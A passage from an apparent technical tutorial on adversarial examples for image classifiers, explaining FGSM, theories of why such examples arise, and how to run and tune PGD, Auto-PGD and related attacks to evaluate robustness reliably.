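4. Clip every pixel to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.
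5. Run the model on the result and record whether the answer is wrong.

The original formula has no clipping step, but without one the attack can produce pixel values outside the valid range. Clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value, so the result stays within the budget. The clipped image is still the best solution to the linearised problem, because the valid range, like ε, limits each pixel separately. However, clipping can weaken the attack. A black background pixel in an MNIST digit cannot get darker, so it does not change if its derivative is negative.

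For each image, computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and checking the result takes another forward pass. FGSM therefore needs 10,000 backward passes for 10,000 images, while an attack with 20 steps needs 200,000.

The targeted form lowers the loss on a chosen class $t$ instead of raising the loss on the true class, so the sign in front of ε flips:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

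Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, chose the target class $t$ either at random or as the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With the least likely class and an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, one step cut an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2%. Every wrong answer lowers the accuracy, whether or not it is $t$.

### The linear explanation

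Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from their argument that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear. Researchers had previously attributed them to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting.

In a linear classifier, the worst change within an L-infinity budget of ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With *n* features and an average absolute weight of *m*, the shift is ε*mn*, which grows with the number of features even when ε is fixed.

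For an MNIST image, *n* is 784. If every weight has size 0.02 and ε is 0.1, the worst-case perturbation changes the score by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.57. In a two-class logistic model, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Lowering that score by 1.57 reduces the probability to 36%, which changes the predicted class.

Random noise of the same size has very little effect. If each pixel moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, it adds or subtracts 0.002, and most of these contributions cancel. The typical shift is ε*m*√*n*, or 0.056, which would leave the probability between about 72% and 74%. The adversarial shift is √784 = 28 times as large. With the 150,528 features of an ImageNet input, the ratio would be 388. A model can therefore tolerate visible noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the signs.

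Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A ReLU unit leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. To check how linear the resulting network was, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against ε. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the misclassifications persisted over wide ranges of ε. Adversarial examples thus filled broad regions, which also helps explain why the same example often fools several models.

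"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares the mistakes that different models make on examples made to fool a deep maxout network. When a shallow softmax model, which has a single linear layer, also got such an example wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%.

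### The 2014 experiments

In the best-known result, GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a single step of ε = 0.007. Error rates on whole test sets are a better measure of how general the weakness was.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
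| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The RBF network was wrong on more than half the images but assigned almost no confidence to those answers, as the linear explanation would predict for a nonlinear model. It was also a poor classifier, and attempts to build similar but deeper networks resulted in high training error.

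Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations for adversarial examples. The first was that they come from the quirks of individual models, in which case averaging over many models should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples, and 87.9% when the attack used the gradient of only one member. The second was that classifiers never learn what real data looks like, in which case a model trained to represent the input distribution should do better. The one they tried had an error rate of 97.5%.

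They then used FGSM for adversarial training, averaging the loss on each original image with the loss on its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM images as the network's weights changed. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of ±ε on each pixel instead left the error rate at 86.2%, which fits the arithmetic above, since such noise hardly changes the score. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on unmodified images, to an average of 0.78% over five runs with a larger network.

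These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it is only a lower limit on the error that a stronger attack would cause. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the ordinary score can also grow in proportion to *n*, which keeps the ratio between the adversarial shift and the score constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both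 cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate instead. Designers normally initialise weights with a typical size proportional to 1/√*n*, which keeps the signal steady from layer to layer. Substituting this into ε*mn* makes the shift grow with √*n*, so four times as many pixels double it. The researchers proved this for a wide range of untrained networks and found the same pattern after training, though strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds experimental evidence that dimension matters for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

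These results conflict less than they appear to, because in both cases the shift matters only relative to the score it has to overcome. A shift of 1.57 is enough to overturn a score of 1 but has little effect on a score of 50. Enlarging a digit by interpolation copies the same information into more pixels, so the evidence for the right class grows along with the attack. An untrained network's ordinary score does not grow like this because its weights have no relation to the data.

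Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted every pixel in the right half equally. An attacker had to turn that half grey to reach the boundary, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. In their account, the boundary must also be tilted along directions in which the data hardly varies, so that it lies close to the data.

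The most awkward evidence is that robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. To check whether this was a cause or a side effect, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with a direct penalty on curvature. It kept 36.3% accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, also trained networks to have a nearly linear loss around each image, and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under a strong attack.

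Curvature in the loss can reduce how far an attacker has to move an image to change the network's answer. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the answer changes, and its slope at the image is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker has to move the image a distance of 1. If the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance, a distance of 0.5 is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic concerns the slope of the loss surface, which is a separate property from its straightness. A straight loss surface is easy to attack only when its many small slopes add up to a steep total slope. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability closely tracked the average size of the gradient, which supports the arithmetic. The broader claim that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples has held up much less well.

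### Features, bugs and overlapping representations

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that trained networks give weight to patterns people cannot see because those patterns predict the class. They call these patterns non-robust features, meaning correlations that help on ordinary data but that a small change to the input can reverse.

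To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained on this data still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose each new class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained information about the real classes.

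That is strong evidence that non-robust features exist, but weaker evidence that they explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. At small ε, a sizeable share of successful attacks left the copies almost unaffected. The researchers call these attacks adversarial bugs, which exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Beyond a certain ε, most successful attacks affected the copies too, which suggests that these attacks used features of the data.

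In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built a version of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, that contained only these features. Networks trained on it with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy they would get from normal images. Representations from diffusion models, which learn without labels by removing noise from images, reached only 14.1%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to general information about the image.

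Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that when a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features overlap, and an attacker can activate many of them slightly to produce a large error in another. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally made the model more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not control overlap directly in a real network, so their evidence there is indirect. As in the 2014 argument, many small effects add up, but here they do so inside the network as well as at the input.

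Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. Every image is therefore close to some part of the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore et al. note that researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples, and that the linear theory does not easily explain why many-step attacks work so much better than FGSM.

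### What a single step is good for

FGSM does not depend on any of these theories. It works whenever the loss is close enough to linear over a distance of ε, and an adversarial example it finds is as valid as one from a stronger attack. This makes it a good first check on an evaluation. An ordinarily trained image classifier should lose much of its accuracy at the usual values of ε. If it does not, the evaluator should look for a mistake in the pixel scale or the gradient before running attacks that need more compute. A one-step attack is also useful for comparing many small models. Gorton and Lewis used an L2 version, with a little noise added first, to compare 30 toy models.

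A sweep over ε also takes little compute. The direction of the step does not depend on ε, so the evaluator computes the gradient once per image and then needs only one forward pass for each budget. However, measured accuracy can rise with the budget. In the ImageNet test by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy under the one-step attack was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The longer step had gone past some of the adversarial examples. Counting an image as broken at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded removes this error and gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy.

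A failed attack, by contrast, shows only that one altered image within the budget does not fool the network. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a distance of ε away, so FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD.

Models trained on one-step examples can also have a problem that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. FGSM uses the true class to compute its step, and the resulting change is so predictable that a network can learn to identify the class from it. Their ImageNet network became more accurate on FGSM images than on unmodified ones. The 2014 maxout network leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to explain its low error rate.

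Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness, and suggest using the model's predicted class instead. For images that the model classifies correctly, the two labels are the same, so the attack does not change. A targeted step towards a random or least likely class avoids using the true label on every image, which makes it the better quick check for such a model. But it is still a single step, and a claim of robustness needs to be tested with an iterative attack, which can correct its direction after each step.

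## Running projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. The evaluator has to choose the number of steps, their size, the number of restarts and the loss, and a poor choice of any of these can make a weak model look robust.

### The algorithm

If $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, one step of the L-infinity attack is

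$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size. The projection Π replaces an input outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The attack climbs the loss, so the word "descent" can confuse. Mądry and colleagues explain the name by describing the attack as descent on the negative loss.

For each image that the model classifies correctly, the evaluator does the following:

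1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Run the model on the result. If the answer is wrong, save the image and stop. Otherwise, remember the point if its loss is the highest so far, and return to the gradient computation until the steps run out.
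6. If no step succeeded, start again from a new random point, up to the chosen number of restarts.

The targeted form subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss on the chosen class, as in FGSM. Checking the model's prediction at every step takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass for the next gradient already produces it. However, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) do not check and always run every step.

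The allowed inputs form a ball around the original image, meaning all the points within a distance ε of it in the chosen norm. Under L-infinity, the projection limits each pixel separately:

$$\delta_i\;\rightarrow\;\min\big(\varepsilon,\max(-\varepsilon,\delta_i)\big).$$

If ε is 0.1 and a step moves a pixel from its original value of 0.95 to 1.08, the projection reduces it to 1.05, and clipping to the valid range then reduces it to 1. The order of these two operations does not matter because both apply to each pixel separately.

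Under L2, the projection shortens the whole change if it is too long:

$$\delta\;\rightarrow\;\delta\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big).$$

With ε = 0.5, projection scales a change of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, down to (0.3, 0.4). Clipping to the valid range afterwards never lengthens the change, so the result stays within the budget, though it may not be the nearest allowed point. The L2 attack also replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, so every step has length α before projection, which makes α easier to choose.

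### From repeated FGSM to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step and clips the result after each step. They started from the original image and changed each colour value by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let the attack reach the edge of the ε budget without too much computation.

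They also ran a targeted version towards the class that the network considered least likely, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. On all 50,000 validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest budget, but accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε reached 32. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48. The least-likely-class version fooled the network on most images even when ε was fairly small.

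In the June 2017 first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues called the many-step attack FGSM$^k$ and noted that it was essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. They started it from random points and treated it as a general way to solve the attacker's maximisation problem. Usage of the name still varies, and Croce and Hein call the attack PGD whether it starts from the original image or from a random point nearby, so an evaluator should state which starting point was used.

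### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose an input has one feature, ε is 1, and perturbing the feature by δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². The model answers wrongly whenever the loss rises by more than 0.1. The slope, 1 − 4δ, is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the change in loss is −1. The attack fails, although any δ between about 0.14 and 0.36 would have worked.

PGD from δ = 0 with a step of 0.1 goes as follows:

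| Step | δ | Loss | Slope | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Right |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.6 | Right |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | Wrong |

The attack succeeds at the second step. If it continues, δ alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 forever, because the sign of the slope determines the direction of each step but not its size. The maximum of 0.125 is between these values, at δ = 0.25. Halving the step size to 0.05 at δ = 0.2 reaches it exactly.

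Other settings fail on the same loss. With a step of 0.5, PGD from 0 alternates between 0 and 0.5, where the loss is 0. Ten steps of 0.01 reach only 0.1. With a step of 0.3 from δ = 0.05, the attack alternates between 0.35, where it succeeds, and 0.05, where it fails. After an even number of steps it returns to 0.05, so an evaluator who tests only the last point would call the input robust.

A random start can make up for a bad step size. With a step of 0.5 and a starting point drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, one run succeeds about 45% of the time, and at least one of five runs succeeds about 95% of the time.

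Doldo and colleagues found such cycles in real image classifiers. They observed them only on the boundary of the ball, where steps push the point out and the projection brings it back, and never around a maximum inside it. In fixed-step PGD, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to a point it has visited will repeat the same cycle and never succeed. The evaluator can stop the attack there without changing the result. This shortcut does not work with momentum, because the next point then also depends on earlier steps.

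A test of early stopping used 12 robust models and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Accuracy under attack was identical with and without early stopping. It saved between 90% and 96% of the steps for eight of the models and a little under half for two. For the other two it saved less than 2%, because cycles rarely formed within the limit.

### The loss surface and the first-order conjecture

The loss of a neural network can have many maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at a low one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each image, until the loss levelled off. They did this for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

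For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The points PGD reached were far apart, about as far as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface had many separate peaks of about the same height, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached.

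Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD. A model robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared considering only these attacks to the practice in cryptography of considering only attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but expected first-order methods to have difficulty finding them.

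The 100,000 restarts are strong evidence that PGD gives consistent results on those ten images, but weaker evidence that it is the best method, because all the runs used the same loss and the same kind of step and could share a weakness. Mądry and colleagues found such a weakness when they tested their own MNIST model, which they had trained against L-infinity changes. Under L2, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, which allows changes large enough to alter the digit a person sees. An attack that used only the model's predictions, without gradients, showed that the model was much less robust than the PGD results suggested. The researchers suspected that the network's first layer, which had learned to threshold pixel values, hid the gradient. The successful attack was not first-order, so it does not contradict the conjecture, but it shows that a model can resist PGD without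 being robust.

A high loss also does not guarantee a wrong answer, as the softmax arithmetic for models with three or more classes implies. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a real case in which they altered one image in two ways, both within 8/255:

| Altered image | Cross-entropy loss | Probability of true class | Highest wrong class | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.196 | 30.25% | 20.24% | Right |
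| B | 1.057 | 34.74% | 57.45% | Wrong |

An attack fools the model only if a wrong class becomes more probable than the true one, but cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. That probability is lower in image A, so PGD with this loss would choose A over B even though only B fools the model. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 test images for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, and PGD's versions of those images had a higher average loss than the successful versions from the other attack. So even if the conjecture were exactly right about the loss, another first-order attack could still fool the network on more images.

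In a separate test with 500 steps, PGD succeeded on 1.84% of images that Carlini and Wagner's attack missed, and their attack succeeded on 1.57% that PGD missed.

### Choosing the steps and restarts

The number of steps multiplied by the step size limits how far any pixel can travel. A pixel that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach +ε. Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 when they tested a range of ε values, so a pixel could travel 2.5ε in total, enough to reach the boundary from any starting point and then move along it. Their main MNIST attack used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, so a pixel could travel only 0.4 and could not cross the full range of 0.6.

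If the steps are too small, PGD can look weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines such a case from an earlier paper on cybersecurity classifiers. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size increased from 0.01, and it was stronger than FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 or more. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to normalised tabular data, but the same limit applies to images, because ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.3. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. With that size, the attack reaches the boundary only if it starts at the original input and never changes direction, so a larger step size is safer with a random start.

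A step of ε/4 is a common choice. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used it with 20 steps, a random start and three restarts on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. Each pixel could travel up to 5ε. But the best step size varies between models, as Croce and Hein found with 100 steps, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. The table gives accuracy under attack for four CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255:

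| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |

A step of 2ε moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative to one edge of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the ball. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search, which they think works better when a defence has made the gradient unreliable. This step size was the worst choice on the first and last models in the table. Testing the feature-scattering model only at ε/4 would have given an accuracy more than nine points higher than the largest step did, and even the 57% from the largest step was far above the 36.6% that the AutoAttack ensemble later found.

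Most successful attacks need few steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4, and the median image was misclassified after three steps. In robust models, the median was two or three steps among the images that PGD attacked successfully. A few images take hundreds or thousands of steps, so Doldo and colleagues followed earlier advice to allow 1,000. Doubling the number of steps is a simple check on whether a run was long enough. If accuracy under attack falls noticeably, the shorter run had not converged.

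A PGD attack with many steps can still be weak, because it can get stuck at a poor solution. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations. Very small steps delayed this but did not improve the final result.

Loss curves are a limited measure of robustness. Durgule compared two Fashion-MNIST models, adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, their average losses ended at 0.388 and 0.440, and their accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%. At ε = 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule contrasted these last two accuracies with the similar losses, but the losses were measured at ε = 0.1, where they would be expected to be similar because the accuracies are too. A flat curve suggests that the attack has converged at the tested budget, but it is weak evidence about robustness at a larger one.

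Restarts lower accuracy more for some models than for others. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack by 2.8 percentage points. Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack whenever it entered a cycle, within a total of 500 steps per image. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single start. The extra computation goes mainly to images that the model still classifies correctly after each attack. If 5,000 images are still classified correctly after 100 steps from each of five starts, those images alone require 2.5 million backward passes.

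### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein identified the fixed step size as one of PGD's main weaknesses. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on a concave surface with one peak, as the one-dimensional example showed. PGD also does not adjust for how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

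Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, so it can explore the whole ball, and reduces the step as the search goes on. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. A second projection keeps the result within the budget.

At set checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early search has longer to explore. The algorithm halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

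- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. In the one-dimensional example, without momentum and with a first step of 0.1, only the first two of the 22 steps before the first checkpoint raise the loss. The algorithm therefore returns to δ = 0.2, halves the step to 0.05 and reaches the maximum at 0.25.

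Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on two robust MNIST models and two robust CIFAR-10 models. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with any of seven step sizes. When given more steps, Auto-PGD explored for longer, so its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A better step rule does not help if the gradient is zero. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its softmax probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$ is

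$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. An L-infinity attack uses only the gradient's signs, so in exact arithmetic its small size would not matter. But a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the pixels unchanged.

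Multiplying the logits by a constant is enough to cause this. Multiplying them by 200, for example, doesn't change the model's answer for any input, because the order of the logits stays the same. But if the original logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probability of the second class falls from 24% to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

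Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient, and accuracy under attack fell sharply. The division does not change the model's predicted classes, so the adversarial examples are also valid for the original model.

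Changing the loss also solves the problem. In their full test, the same model kept 78.94% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy at every step size they tried, only slightly below its 81.30% on unaltered images. With a loss from Carlini and Wagner, PGD with a step of ε/4 lowered this to 40.28%. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y .$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit, so unlike cross-entropy, it directly reflects the model's answer. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class true, the loss is −1.0. If an attack changes the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the loss rises to 0.4. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein pointed out that extreme scaling could in principle hide its gradient too.

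They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the same example it rises from −1/1.9 ≈ −0.53 to 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.27. Multiplying all the logits by 200, or adding the same number to each, leaves these values unchanged. While the answer is right, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator favours inputs on which the top wrong class is close to the true class and well ahead of the third. It also means that the loss needs at least three classes, so it is unavailable for a two-class malware detector.

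### The comparison over 43 models

Croce and Hein tested how much the step rule and the loss matter on 43 published models trained for L-infinity robustness. They ran six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Of the six versions, PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy.

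| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum, ε/4 | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss affected average accuracy more than the choice of step rule. Switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered it by more than four points with either step rule, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

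No loss was best for every model. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the others: PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 left 44.81% accuracy with cross-entropy, 45.77% with CW and 46.30% with DLR. On individual models, CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. It therefore makes sense to run both cross-entropy and DLR and combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does.

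The comparison also tests the conjecture about first-order attacks. Auto-PGD uses only gradients and finds higher losses than PGD, but the gains were small on the models Mądry and colleagues trained. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 44.56% on CIFAR-10 and 89.40% on MNIST, compared with 44.83% and 90.88% for ordinary PGD with a step size of ε/4. The conjecture is therefore close to right for models like those that inspired it, but badly wrong for defences such as Atzmon and colleagues', where another first-order attack halved the accuracy that remained under PGD.

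Doldo and colleagues disputed Auto-PGD's advantage, arguing that the 2020 comparison was unfair to fixed-step PGD because it let the attack waste steps in cycles. In their tests with cross-entropy, fixed-step PGD left five of seven CIFAR models with lower accuracy than Auto-PGD did, sometimes by ten points or more.

One of those results conflicts with the earlier data. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, Doldo and colleagues measured 62.02% accuracy under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein had found 61.86% and 61.47% with the same model, loss, ε and total number of steps. The PGD figures nearly agree, but the Auto-PGD figures differ by almost eight points, so a difference in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD probably explains much of its weak performance. Their tests still support fixed-step PGD as a good first attack. On four of five ImageNet models, accuracy under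 fixed-step PGD was within one point of the accuracy reported for RobustBench's ensemble, which requires more computation.

### Newer losses and step rules

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how rounding errors distort the cross-entropy gradient even before it becomes exactly zero. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides the logits at every step by the gap between the two highest before computing cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when differentiating. Logits of 400, 200 and 20 would become 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 again. MIFPE keeps the information from every class, whereas the CW and DLR losses use only two or three logits.

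Yu and colleagues asked what the gap should be after scaling. If it is too large, the wrong classes get almost no probability and the gradient vanishes, but scaling it down too far also shrinks the gradient. For a two-class model, the relevant factor in their formula is $t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is the gap after scaling. This factor is 0.269 at MIFPE's value of $t = 1$, peaks at 0.278 when $t$ is about 1.28, and falls to $4 \times 10^{-8}$ when $t$ is 20. Their version, T-MIFPE, uses the best value of $t$ and produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, CW, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Judging by the two-class formula, most of the benefit comes from scaling the gap at all rather than from choosing its exact value.

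Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to avoid images like A in their example, which have a high loss but do not fool the model. SDM first lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages keep that probability low while lowering the second-highest probability, then the third-highest and so on, so that more of the total probability goes to one wrong class. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps each. Of the 190 images on which PGD had failed and Carlini and Wagner's attack had succeeded, SDM failed on only 20.

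On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, with 500 steps each, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of images, Auto-PGD on 57.28% and SDM on 58.79%. The difference was larger on a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, where PGD succeeded on 48.47% and SDM on 54.43%. Carlini and Wagner's older attack achieved most of that improvement, succeeding on 53.70%. At budgets of 16/255 and above, Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than SDM on the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training. Liu and colleagues chose SDM's numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and they warn that a new architecture or dataset may need different ones.

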